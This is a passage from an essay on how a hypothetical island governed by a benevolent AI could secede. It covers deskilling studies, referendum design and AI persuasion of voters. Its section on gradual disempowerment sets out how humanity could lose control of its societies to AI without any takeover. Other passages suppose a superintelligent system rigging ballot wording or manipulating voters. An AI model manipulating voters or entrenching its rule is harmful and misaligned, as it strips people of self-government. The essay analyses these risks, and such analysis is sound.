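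A Norwegian trial came closer to the islanders' situation because the doctors lost access to AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

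| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had help. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

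Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted examinations, so they may have been expecting a prompt. The Norwegians had gone back to working without AI. If that explanation is right, the Polish decline came partly from a habit that fades, which would be good news for the islanders.

But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error around the final rate runs from about 23 to roughly 31 per cent, and the low end would be nearly as bad as the Polish result. Some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Both studies lasted months or a few years, and the doctors never stopped doing colonoscopies. An island doctor who had watched a machine do them for 20 years would be in a very different position.

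A doctor looking for a growth on a screen has a clear target and relies partly on a trained eye. Some police work is similar, such as spotting a forged passport. We can't learn much from either study about how well a judge decides which of two witnesses is lying, because a judge may never find out whether she was right.

### People who learn with AI

If AI rule lasts long enough, most islanders will never have learned the skills of government. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence, distinguishes this "never-skilling" from deskilling, the loss of skills people once had. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, deskilling is in principle the easiest such failure to repair, because the remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. People who never learned a skill have to start from the beginning.

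In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a code library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that those who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

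The gap between programmers who used AI and those who did not was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. An official who checks a budget she did not write needs a similar skill.

Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns of use. Programmers who let the AI write everything averaged 39 per cent, and those who repeatedly asked it to fix their errors averaged 24 per cent. Those who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent. Those who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86 per cent, the highest of the six groups. But that group had only two people, and none of the six had more than seven. The programmers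 also chose their own methods, so those who were already better learners may have asked better questions.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments, with 1,222 people in all. In the first, some people solved fraction problems with an AI assistant that disappeared without warning before the last three. They solved 57 per cent of those three, against 74 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout. The comparison was flawed because weak students in the AI group could copy answers and stay in the analysis, while weak students working alone failed and dropped out of it. A second experiment tested everyone beforehand to correct this, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77.

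In the first experiment, the AI group also skipped more of the final problems, 20 per cent against 11 per cent. In the second, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Giving up sooner would matter in government, where a fraud trial can involve thousands of pages of dull evidence. However, the participants were paid the same whether or not they got the answers right, so they had less reason to persist than a judge has.

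Other results point in different directions:

- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse than others once it was gone.
- In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI to diagnose a problem did no worse on follow-up questions without it, and the less educated did slightly better.
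- Riva and colleagues report that customer-support staff kept part of their gains in speed during outages of their AI assistant.
- They also report a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved the juniors' drafting most, but on a later task without AI only the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had it.

The lawyers are the closest of these groups to judges and legislators. Their results suggest that people who already know a trade can learn more of it from AI, while beginners may use AI to get good results without learning much. This is a problem for an island where nearly everyone would be a beginner, because people there might not learn much about governing from AI.

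Beginners may also misjudge how much they have learned. In a board-game experiment reported in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with AI help did better while they had it but not reliably better afterwards. They still rated their own unassisted play more highly than people who had never had help rated theirs. Islanders who had governed with the system's help might be similarly overconfident, so a panel judging their readiness should watch them work alone rather than ask them how they think they would do.

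Almost all these experiments lasted between a few minutes and a few months, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that such results do not by themselves establish lasting loss of skill. Ordinary company records cannot settle the question either. They show how much work people do with AI, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that this is mostly evidence of people using skills they already have, and reveals little about whether the next generation is acquiring any.

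*The enrichment paradox* (2026) tries to look further ahead by fitting a mathematical model of forgetting to data from four fields. The fastest rate of forgetting is about 25 times the slowest, and physical skills such as flying last much longer than facts crammed for an exam. The model takes the disputed Polish figures at face value, so its exact rates deserve little trust, but the general pattern agrees with older research. If the pattern holds for government, police officers who had not driven a patrol car for years would regain their skill sooner than officials who had gone as long without reading a balance sheet.

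### Why a better system leaves people less prepared

People have little reason to practise something that a machine does better. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that uses an automated checker to catch errors and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice. In the paper's numerical example, an organisation with a mediocre checker catches 86.8 per cent of errors, and still catches 75 per cent at the moment the checker fails, because its staff have stayed in practice. An organisation with an excellent checker catches 99.3 per cent, but it stops paying for practice and catches only 21.5 per cent at the moment the checker fails.

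The figures come from chosen assumptions, not from a real organisation. The organisation in the example knows that its staff will lose their skills and still decides that practice is not worthwhile, so the loss does not depend on carelessness. An AI government far better than any human one would give islanders the same reason to stop training surgeons. Good AI rule could therefore make them less able to secede than mediocre AI rule would.

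Some regulators already require skilled workers to keep practising, rather than leaving the choice to the organisation. Gan and Gan describe American rules under which a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts, or five twelve-hour ones, every three months. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before working alone again. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules are based on the assumption that skilled people who stop practising need a refresher within months, and that a week or so of supervised work is enough to restore their skills.

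Examinations that ban AI also help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive-programming website from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern that the study links to handing work to AI was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. One explanation is that only people who used AI to learn can qualify through contests that ban it. An island could likewise select its trainee judges through examinations that ban AI.

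### Gradual disempowerment

A people might keep all its skills and still lose the power to use them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its societies without any AI seizing power.

The argument is that governments serve people partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff the police and run the courts. A dictator who wants to fire on a crowd, for example, has to find soldiers willing to do it. If AI systems earn most of the money, patrol the streets and decide court cases, a government no longer needs its citizens' cooperation, and elections may not be enough to make it listen. Competition speeds this up, because companies and armies that insist on keeping people in charge fall behind those that do not. Companies that profit from the change can then spend the money on political influence,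 which makes the change harder for voters to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of states that can ignore their citizens because they live on oil revenue instead of taxes. The example is suggestive but has exceptions such as Norway, which earns a great deal from oil and is one of the freest countries in the world, probably because its democracy was well established before it found oil. Similarly, a country with strong human institutions might keep them after AI took over most of the work, while an island that had never had such institutions would be much more vulnerable.

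Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out resistance. In real societies, people notice what is happening to them, disagree about it, organise and fight back. Jedlička compares technology to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious political conflict before such AI exists.

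This is a fair criticism of any prediction that people will become irrelevant without resisting. An island voting to leave AI rule would be the sort of resistance Jedlička has in mind. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance gets harder with time. A strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers' labour, and AI police could stop a protest before it started. Both sides could therefore be right about different periods. Resistance is likely to work while people still staff the police and the power stations, and may fail a generation later.

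Both sides agree that predictions can be self-fulfilling. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning a job once they think AI will soon take it. If islanders became convinced that nobody could ever govern without the system, few of them would study law or accountancy, and after 20 years the islanders would be unable to govern without it.

The system on the island has wronged no one, so it would presumably let the islanders vote and respect the result. Gradual disempowerment matters to them mainly as a reason not to wait, because their skills and bargaining power might decline even if they always kept the formal right to leave.

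### What the islanders could keep and rebuild

An experienced judge who was 35 when the system took over would be 65 thirty years later. Until then, the islanders could bring people like her back, have them practise under supervision for some weeks or months, and put them to work teaching others. After about 30 years, almost nobody would be left to bring back. When these people reach retirement age matters more than any measured rate of forgetting, though this conclusion comes from arithmetic about careers, not from a study.

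The system could hand over land titles, medical histories and tax accounts in a day, but the islanders could use them only if they were in a form that people could interpret without an AI. The law might be the worst problem. If the system had written rules too intricate for any human lawyer to follow, the islanders would do better to borrow simpler ones, as Turkey did in 1926 when it adopted most of Switzerland's civil code. They would still need people who could apply the borrowed laws.

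Manual procedures work if staff know them. In May 2021 a cyberattack forced Ireland's public health service to shut down all its computers. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and kept treating emergencies, but they cancelled many appointments, and the service needed about four months to restore its systems. Irish staff already knew how to treat patients and had only lost their records and messages. An island that also relied on AI for diagnoses would struggle much more without it, so it should practise working without the AI while the AI is still available to help.

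Institutions are the slowest to rebuild, because they depend on people trusting each other to follow the rules. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2011* found that the 20 fastest-reforming countries of the twentieth century took an average of 17 years to get the army out of politics, 20 years to build a bureaucracy that worked reasonably well, and 27 years to bring corruption under reasonable control. Most of them started poorer and more violent than the island would be, so the islanders could hope to do better, though they would be unwise to plan on doing it in five years.

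A police force can be set up quickly, but it may not last. In 2004 Georgia dismissed its entire traffic police, about 15,000 notoriously corrupt officers, and within months had a smaller new force on the roads, which soon became one of the country's most trusted institutions. Timor-Leste also built a police force from nothing in a few years, giving recruits about three months of basic training, but the force fell apart in the capital in 2006. Georgia already had a working state with an interior ministry, which the Timorese lacked and the islanders would lack too.

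The following estimates assume that nobody on the island has done the job before and that the islanders are as well educated as Icelanders. They are inferred from ordinary training times and the cases above, and could easily be wrong by several years.

| Work | With outside staff or the system's help | With island staff alone |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | 6 to 12 months | 3 to 5 years |
| Taxes and budgets | about 1 year | 4 to 6 years |
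| Courts | 1 to 2 years | 7 to 10 years |
| General medicine and nursing | at once | 6 to 10 years |
| Specialist surgery | at once | 12 to 15 years |

AI teaching might shorten some of this. Riva and colleagues describe a trial in which 194 physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from a good class. A superintelligent teacher could presumably do better. But students would still have to practise. A surgeon, for example, needs to perform hundreds of operations on real patients before she should operate unsupervised.

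A five-year transition would therefore be long enough for the police and the tax office, and for the courts if foreign judges sat beside the new ones, but far too short to train school leavers as surgeons. The islanders would have to hire surgeons from abroad, pay the system to keep performing surgery, or start training their own surgeons 12 to 15 years before they left.

They would also need more trained people than they had jobs for. Gan and Gan calculate that if replacements take four years to become useful and a tenth of existing skill disappears each year, an organisation has to start with 37 per cent more than it needs. An island that needed 50 judges would have to begin with 69.

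The islanders could avoid much of this delay by practicing their skills under AI rule, as reactor operators do. Human judges might hear one case in 20, and human doctors might run one ward in each hospital, with the system ready to step in. Patients on that ward would probably get slightly worse care, so the islanders would have to ask for volunteers or limit the ward to routine treatment. A system that had wronged no one should have no objection to this, so a refusal would give the islanders reason to distrust it.

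## Who votes, on what question and by what majority

A vote on secession can show that most voters want to leave, but not that they will be able to govern. In January 2011 almost 99 per cent of South Sudan's voters chose independence, and civil war broke out within three years. An even larger majority chose independence in Norway in 1905, and the new state worked well.

This is why plebiscitary theories require capacity as well as a majority. A vote has some bearing on capacity, because a new government needs people to work for it. If most of the island's trained nurses want to keep the system, many of them may move to its other territories if they lose the vote. But the ballot is secret, so the panel judging the islanders' readiness would have to ask the nurses whether they meant to stay.

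### Who belongs to the electorate

Texas voters approved secession by about three to one in February 1861, but nearly a third of the people in Texas were enslaved and had no vote. Hardly anyone would now accept that result as the will of the majority. Political theorists have proposed two general principles for deciding who should vote. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, while the all-subjected principle includes everyone whom the decision legally binds.

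Martí (2021), in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Secession and the Demos Problem*, applies both principles to Catalonia. Its departure would affect all Spaniards, the rest of the European Union, neighbours such as Andorra and Morocco, and perhaps much of Latin America, so the all-affected principle would implausibly give all of them a vote. The all-subjected principle looks narrower but gives contradictory answers. Catalans seem to be the right electorate because their decision to leave would bind Catalans, but so do all Spaniards, because their decision to keep the country whole would bind all Spaniards. Martí thinks both principles are useful for deciding whether prisoners or long-term immigrants should vote, because in those cases nobody disputes which people is sovereign.

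The choice of electorate can decide the result. Luque (2020), in *The “Who”*, imagines that 51 per cent of Catalans want to leave Spain and 90 per cent of all people in Spain want them to stay. Philpott would count only the Catalans, because letting one group vote on another's self-government would defeat its purpose. Luque replies that this assumes Catalans and Spaniards are separate groups, which is the point in dispute. His reply restates Jennings's objection, which would matter even more on the island. If there were 50 million people under the system and all of them voted, the islanders would lose even if they were unanimous.

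In Martí's view, neither people may impose its will on the other. Ideally both agree to let the smaller people decide, as happened with Scotland in 2014. If the larger refuses to negotiate, Martí would compare the wrong of keeping the region against its will with the wrong of letting it leave against the will of the rest of the country. If 90 per cent of a region desperately want to leave and 52 per cent of the rest of the country would mildly prefer it to stay, keeping the region looks clearly worse than letting it go. This comparison is sensible but gives little help when the region itself is divided.

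The islanders have a good case for letting only residents vote. When an employee resigns, her colleagues and customers may suffer, and she may owe them notice, but they do not vote on whether she can leave. People in the system's other territories could similarly claim a hearing, compensation and continued use of any data centres they needed. A vote would give them much more, because they could use it to decide permanently how other people were governed.

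Deciding who counts as a resident is harder. In *Morality and Legality of Secession*, Bossacoma Busquets (2019) proposes that the voters be the people who would become citizens of the new state. He also thinks a secessionist movement in a democracy should use the existing electoral roll unless it has a compelling reason not to. If it changes the roll, its opponents can call a vote for secession a fraud but still accept a vote against it.

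Montenegro shows how much the electoral roll can matter. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, examined Montenegro's referendum plans in *Opinion on the compatibility of the existing legislation in Montenegro* (2005). Serbia's government had written to the commission arguing that Montenegrins living in Serbia should vote. But the commission had already approved a rule letting Yugoslav citizens vote in Montenegro after living there for two years, because citizens of a federal state normally vote where they live.

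In May 2006, Montenegro voted for independence with 55.5 per cent in favour, just over the 55 per cent the law required. Wikipedia's *2006 Montenegrin independence referendum* gives the count as 230,711 to 184,954, so about 3,800 more votes against would have kept Montenegro in its union with Serbia. Serbia had proposed letting Montenegrins who lived in Serbia vote, which could easily have added that many.

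The system keeps the island's population records, so a roll based on them would come from one side of the dispute. The panel should publish the roll and let people correct it. When officials did this in Montenegro, they added more than 21,000 names, according to OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Montenegro Referendum on State-Status* (2006), a report by international election observers. A two-year residence rule would stop either side from bringing in supporters shortly before the vote.

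### What the ballot asks

The more bluntly a question mentions independence, the fewer people tend to support it, a pattern Bossacoma Busquets notes in both Quebec and Scotland. In 1980 Quebec's government asked for a mandate to negotiate both sovereignty and an economic association with Canada, and promised another referendum before anything changed. About 40 per cent said yes. In 1995 it asked whether Quebec should become sovereign after offering Canada a new partnership, and 49.4 per cent said yes on a turnout of 93.5 per cent. People who wanted a separate country and people who only wanted a better deal could both vote yes to either question.

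Canada's Parliament responded with *An Act to give effect to the requirement for clarity* (2000), usually called the Clarity Act. It gives the House of Commons 30 days to decide whether a province's question is clear. A question fails if it merely seeks a mandate to negotiate, or if it mentions other arrangements with Canada in a way that obscures the choice. Both of Quebec's questions would probably have failed. Critics object that the act confuses clarity with bluntness, since a question about a looser union can be clear. They are right, but a yes to it would be a reason to negotiate a looser union, not independence.

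In Alberta's referendum in October 2026, voters could choose to remain in Canada or to start the legal process for a later, binding referendum on separation (Cournoyer, *Albertans overwhelmingly vote to stay in Canada*, 2026). With 89 per cent of the votes counted, about 75 per cent had chosen to remain (BNN Bloomberg, *‘I will honour this mandate’*, 2026). A win for the other side would have been ambiguous, because some people might have wanted a second referendum only to put pressure on the federal government. The defeat is much easier to interpret, because if only about a quarter of voters would start the process, a direct question about leaving would hardly have won more support.

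Small changes in wording can favour one side. The Scottish government wanted to ask "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?", but Britain's Electoral Commission proposed dropping "Do you agree" because the phrase might nudge people towards yes. South Sudan's ballot offered "unity" and "secession" instead of yes and no. Because many voters could not read, it also showed two clasped hands for unity and one open hand for secession.

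Catalonia's 2017 question had a different fault: it combined two issues by asking whether Catalonia should be an independent state in the form of a republic. Bossacoma Busquets describes the reference to a republic as a tactic to attract left-wing opponents of the monarchy.

The islanders could make the same mistake by asking whether people want to live "without advanced AI". Suppose 132,000 people say yes and 108,000 vote to stay under the system. Of those who say yes, 60,000 might want human government with general-purpose AI tools, 50,000 might allow only narrow tools, and 22,000 might want no AI at all. Staying would then be more popular than any single version of leaving. It would be better to ask only whether the island should become an independent state under human government, and to let an elected parliament choose the tools. But the plan that the panel assesses would still need a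 stated assumption about which tools parliament will choose, since the choice affects the islanders' capacity to govern.

A superintelligent system could probably find a question that sounds fair but shifts several per cent of the votes. People with no stake in the result should therefore write the question and test it on volunteers.

### Turnout and boycotts

Catalonia held its 2017 independence referendum after Spain's Constitutional Court had suspended it. Police seized ballot boxes, and most opponents of independence stayed at home. About 90 per cent of those who voted said yes, on a turnout of about 42 per cent, so about 38 per cent of the electorate voted for independence. Pro-independence parties had won 48 per cent of the vote in the 2015 regional election. Real support was probably much closer to half than to 90 per cent, but the referendum could not establish whether a majority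 supported independence.

Supporters of independence can boycott a vote too. In New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, they won 43 per cent of the vote in 2018 and 47 per cent in 2020, but stayed away from a third referendum in 2021. More than 96 per cent of those who voted then rejected independence, on a turnout of 44 per cent.

A minimum turnout makes a boycott more attractive to the side that expects to lose. Suppose the island requires half of its 300,000 voters to take part, and 132,000 people want to leave while 108,000 want to stay. If they all vote, turnout is 80 per cent and the leavers win. If everyone who wants to stay boycotts the vote, turnout is 44 per cent and the result is void.

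The Venice Commission acknowledged that when a referendum requires a minimum turnout, opponents can do more to defeat a proposal by not voting than by voting no, and its general code of practice advises against such requirements. The commission still defended Montenegro's 50 per cent turnout rule, because the country applied it to all referendums and it would have been odd to demand less for independence. If Montenegro wanted a further safeguard, the commission preferred to require yes votes from a fixed share of the whole electorate. A boycott doesn't help opponents under such a rule, because if the island required 40 per cent, the leavers would need 120,000 votes whether or not their opponents voted.

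Montenegro's politicians instead agreed, with help from a European Union envoy, to require 55 per cent of the votes as well as the 50 per cent turnout. As OSCE/ODIHR points out, the higher threshold gave opponents of independence a real chance of winning and therefore a reason to take part. Turnout was 86.5 per cent. A threshold that both sides accept may therefore do more to prevent a boycott than a turnout rule.

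### A simple majority or a higher bar

Scotland's 2014 referendum required only more yes votes than no votes. The main argument for this rule is that it treats every vote equally, whereas under a two-thirds rule one vote to stay cancels two votes to leave. Luque reports that Wellman accepts that a simple majority can leave 49 per cent of people in a state they did not want, but points out that refusing secession altogether could let 1 per cent stop the other 99 from leaving. That is a good argument against giving the minority a veto, but a much weaker one against Montenegro's rule, which at worst lets slightly more than 45 per cent stop slightly less than 55.

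A high threshold can also keep in place an arrangement that most voters have rejected. In 1979 nearly 52 per cent of Scottish voters supported a Scottish parliament within the United Kingdom. The law required yes votes from 40 per cent of the electorate, but only 33 per cent voted yes. Many Scots resented the rule, and Scotland waited another 20 years for its parliament. European Parliament observers in Montenegro heard a prediction that, if the yes vote fell between 50 and 55 per cent, the governing majority would keep working towards independence.

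The main argument for a higher threshold is that voters can replace a bad government at the next election but can seldom undo a secession. Margalit and Raz therefore want a majority large enough to reflect a lasting conviction. Mistakes can also change a very close result. Quebec's 1995 referendum was decided by about 54,000 votes, and officials rejected about 86,000 ballots.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that a region able to threaten secession can avoid having to persuade the rest of the country. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchanan replied that a constitution can allow secession but make it slow and difficult, for example by requiring large majorities and waiting periods.

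Ethiopia's constitution allows ethnic communities to secede. Two-thirds of the members of a community's legislative council must first request this. The federal government then has up to three years to hold a referendum, decided by simple majority. If it passes, the two sides must transfer powers and divide assets. No group has completed the procedure, so nobody knows whether the federal government would allow one to leave.

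Canada has not set a required majority for secession. In its 1998 opinion on Quebec, the Supreme Court left politicians to decide what counts as a clear majority. Under the Clarity Act, the House of Commons judges this after the vote, taking account of the size of the majority, the turnout and anything else it considers relevant. Stéphane Dion, the minister behind the act, defended this by asking what Canada should do if it required 60 per cent and 59 per cent voted yes, or if heavy snow kept people at home. A few months later, Quebec passed its own law, under which half the valid votes plus one is enough. The House of Commons might therefore have judged a 52 per cent vote to leave unclear, even though it would have been enough under Quebec's law.

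Dion's first question is a problem for every threshold, including 50 per cent. Bossacoma Busquets gives a better reason for setting the figure in advance: nobody can judge a majority impartially after seeing who won. On the island, the people who speak for the system should not decide after the vote whether the islanders' majority was clear enough.

The usual reasons for protecting the existing order are also weaker there. A democratic constitution deserves some protection because people agreed to it and can change it, but the islanders may never have agreed to the system and cannot vote it out. Leaving might also be easier to reverse than staying. If the system were willing, it could take the island back within days, but after a long enough stay, there could be nobody left who had ever run a court.

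### The island's count

Suppose the islanders vote on independence and neither side boycotts the vote. Of the 300,000 voters, 240,000 take part, and 132,000 of them vote yes. That is 55 per cent of the votes, 44 per cent of the electorate and 33 per cent of the residents.

| Rule | Yes votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the votes (Scotland, 2014) | 120,001 | Passes |
| 60% turnout and more than half the votes (South Sudan, 2011) | 120,001 | Passes |
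| 40% of the electorate and more than half the votes (Scottish devolution, 1979) | 120,001 | Passes |
| 50% turnout and 55% of the votes (Montenegro, 2006) | 132,000 | Passes exactly |
| More than half the electorate (North Macedonia, for joining or leaving a union) | 150,001 | Fails |
| Two-thirds of the electorate (Soviet law on secession, 1990) | 200,000 | Fails |
| Three-quarters of the electorate (Lithuania, for ending its status as an independent democratic republic) | 225,000 | Fails |

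The share of residents, which makes the result look weakest, is a poor test because it counts every child as a vote to stay. The share of the electorate is more informative. Yes falls 18,001 votes short of a majority of the electorate, and 60,000 people did not vote. If just over 30 per cent of them would like to leave, most of the electorate wants to. For most of the electorate to prefer the system, more than 70 per cent of the non-voters would have to prefer it, which is possible but unlikely if they simply had other things to do that day.

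The strictest rules would be unreasonable. Montenegro itself would have failed the last three rules, since only 47.6 per cent of its electorate voted yes. A procedure that nobody can realistically pass also encourages people to secede without following it. The Soviet Union adopted its two-thirds rule when several republics were already trying to leave, and they ignored it.

The 40 per cent rule suits the island better. At 80 per cent turnout it requires only a simple majority, but the required share of votes rises as turnout falls, reaching two-thirds at 60 per cent. Bossacoma Busquets suggests a sliding scale of this kind as one way to discourage boycotts. Scotland's bad experience with the rule in 1979 is a fair objection, but turnout there was only 64 per cent, and independence is a much bigger step than devolution.

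The island therefore satisfies the rule that suits it best, but the result would be a tie if 12,000 people in the majority, or 5 per cent of all who voted, switched sides.

### Voting again once the terms are known

At the first vote, the islanders would not know what the system would charge for medicine, who would own the power station or how long the handover would take. A second vote would let them decide on a definite offer. It would also show whether the first majority had lasted, without giving anyone's vote extra weight.

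Bossacoma Busquets objects that a second vote is expensive and could become a vote on the agreement instead of on whether to leave. He would rather hold one referendum and require a large majority of elected representatives both before and after it. That could work well in Catalonia or Scotland, but the islanders have no parliament that governs them, so they would need a second referendum instead. It also seems reasonable for people to change their minds about leaving after seeing the terms.

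A more serious problem is that if a second vote can cancel the first, the system can keep the island by offering terrible terms. Canada's Supreme Court faced a similar danger when it set out the duty to negotiate with Quebec. It ruled that the rest of Canada could not ignore a clear vote to leave, but would not have to accept whatever Quebec proposed, because both majorities would be legitimate. The court did not say what would happen if the two sides failed to agree.

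Deadlock would favour the system, because it would go on governing, so the islanders should agree on a time limit beforehand. The two sides might have a year to negotiate, after which the panel would publish its opinion of the system's final offer. If the panel found it fair, the islanders would vote on it. If the system had refused to negotiate or made an unreasonable offer, the panel would set fair interim terms and the islanders would vote on those. A second yes vote would begin the five-year transition.

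A no at either vote should also count for some time. Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, promised not to hold another referendum on separation while in office. British law requires at least seven years between votes on whether Northern Ireland should join the Republic of Ireland. Bossacoma Busquets thinks the wait should depend on how close the result was and whether circumstances have changed. On the island, people who had governed before could still teach others for about 30 years, and a seven-year wait would use up nearly a quarter of that time. A shorter wait would be fairer after a close result, unless the system agreed to let islanders keep practising as judges and doctors in the meantime.

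### A district that wants to stay

The 240,000 votes include 48,000 from a district of 80,000 residents on the south coast, where 18,000 voted to leave and 30,000 to stay. Under Beran's principle of the reiterated vote, the district may remain under the system. Quebec could have faced a similar demand from the Cree in the north of the province. Days before the 1995 referendum, they held their own vote, and about 96 per cent chose to stay with Canada.

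Without the district, 114,000 of the island's remaining 192,000 votes are for leaving, so support rises from 55 to 59.4 per cent. As in the North Wysteria example, more voters also get what they want, 144,000 instead of 132,000.

But the new polity would have 320,000 people, not 400,000, so the panel's findings about the whole island might no longer apply. It would have a fifth fewer people to pay taxes and train as surgeons, but would need almost as many ministries and specialist wards. If the district contained the main hospital or the only deep harbour, the loss would be far worse than a fifth. The panel would have to assess the smaller polity afresh, and its residents would need to know the new border before the second vote.

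If the smaller island failed the test, its government could try to rent beds in the district's hospital or share the harbour. It might have to postpone independence until it had built its own hospital and harbour. It could not solve the problem by forcing the district to secede with it.

The islanders should draw the districts before the first vote and announce the results for each one. Otherwise each side could use the results to draw whatever border suited it.

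### What the majority owes the outvoted

Even after the district has stayed behind, the new state includes 78,000 people who voted against leaving. Many of them will think their neighbours have made a terrible mistake. Unlike the losers of an ordinary election, they may never get a chance to restore the old government.

Voters on the losing side are entitled at least to full citizenship, equal public services and protection against revenge. The constitution should prevent a simple majority from removing these rights, since a simple majority has just outvoted them. The panel should also check whether services in places that voted to stay are as good as elsewhere.

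Anyone who wants to go on living under the system should be able to move. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles gave Germans in land that passed to Poland two years to choose German nationality. Those who chose it had another year to move. They could take their belongings without paying duty and keep the land and houses they left behind. The islanders could copy this and also pay for the move, because the majority's decision makes it necessary. Still, a 70-year-old whose friends all live in one village loses a great deal by moving, however much money they are given.

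The new state could spare many dissenters that choice by letting adults keep consulting the system about their own affairs. A woman who trusts the system more than any human doctor could ask it about her own treatment, if it were willing to answer, without giving it any power over her neighbours. Some supporters of independence would dislike this and might fear that people would slowly come to depend on the system again. But the vote was about who should govern the island, and it gave the majority no authority over whose advice other adults may take.

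If a losing independence movement may try again after some years, people who want to rejoin the system should also be able to call a vote after a similar wait. The system would have to agree to take the island back, and the same 40 per cent rule could apply.

The 18,000 people in the southern district who voted to leave were outvoted there and remain under AI rule on the other side of the new border, although most voters on the island as a whole agreed with them. The new state should offer them citizenship and help with moving, on the same terms as it offers people who want to move the other way.

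## What voters must know, and what they cannot decide for children

An islander voting on secession has to compare a government she knows with one that does not exist yet. To make an informed choice, she would need to know which services would stop or get worse, and when. She would need a fair idea of the likely losses, including how many more children would die each year than under the system. She would also need to know whether the system would take the island back if independence failed, how quickly, and what the island would have to give in exchange.

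Voters often know much less than this. Before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the polling company Ipsos MORI found that people on average thought EU citizens made up 15 per cent of the population, when the true figure was about 5 per cent. A similar mistake about how many islanders depend on the system's hospitals could decide the vote.

### Informed consent

Medical ethics has a well-developed account of what people must know before they agree to something risky. On the usual view, a patient gives informed consent if she is competent to decide, her doctor tells her the relevant facts, she understands them, nobody pressures or manipulates her, and she then authorises the treatment.

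In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), Britain's Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention it, partly because she thought most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

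This is a good test for a referendum because it depends on what matters to voters, not on what experts want them to choose. If campaigners for independence kept quiet about the hospitals for fear that people would vote to stay, they would be repeating the obstetrician's mistake.

A doctor can check that a patient has understood and postpone the operation if she hasn't, but nobody should have this power over voters. Whoever set the test could use it to exclude opponents, as southern American states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. A voter also helps to decide for her neighbours, unlike a patient deciding about her own body.

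Another difference is that no one operates on a patient who never consents, but the system goes on governing the islanders if they never reach a decision, whether or not they ever agreed to it. They therefore need to know the risks of leaving and the risks of staying, including how few of them may still be able to run a court in 20 years if they stay.

### How far AI can move voters

Freedom from manipulation would be the hardest of these conditions to meet if a superintelligent system campaigned to keep the island. Much weaker chatbots already change voters' minds.

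In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles talk to chatbots that argued for a candidate before national elections. The Americans moved two or three points on a 100-point scale. Among Canadians who talked to a chatbot that supported Mark Carney, the share who said they would vote for him rose by five percentage points. The team also tested the chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that opinions on the measure moved by more than ten points.

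A larger study found effects of similar size on policy questions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models with 76,977 British adults across 707 issues. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who started out opposed.

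Chatbots also compare well with human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. In one, chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The conversations took longer than the video, which lasted a minute at most, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

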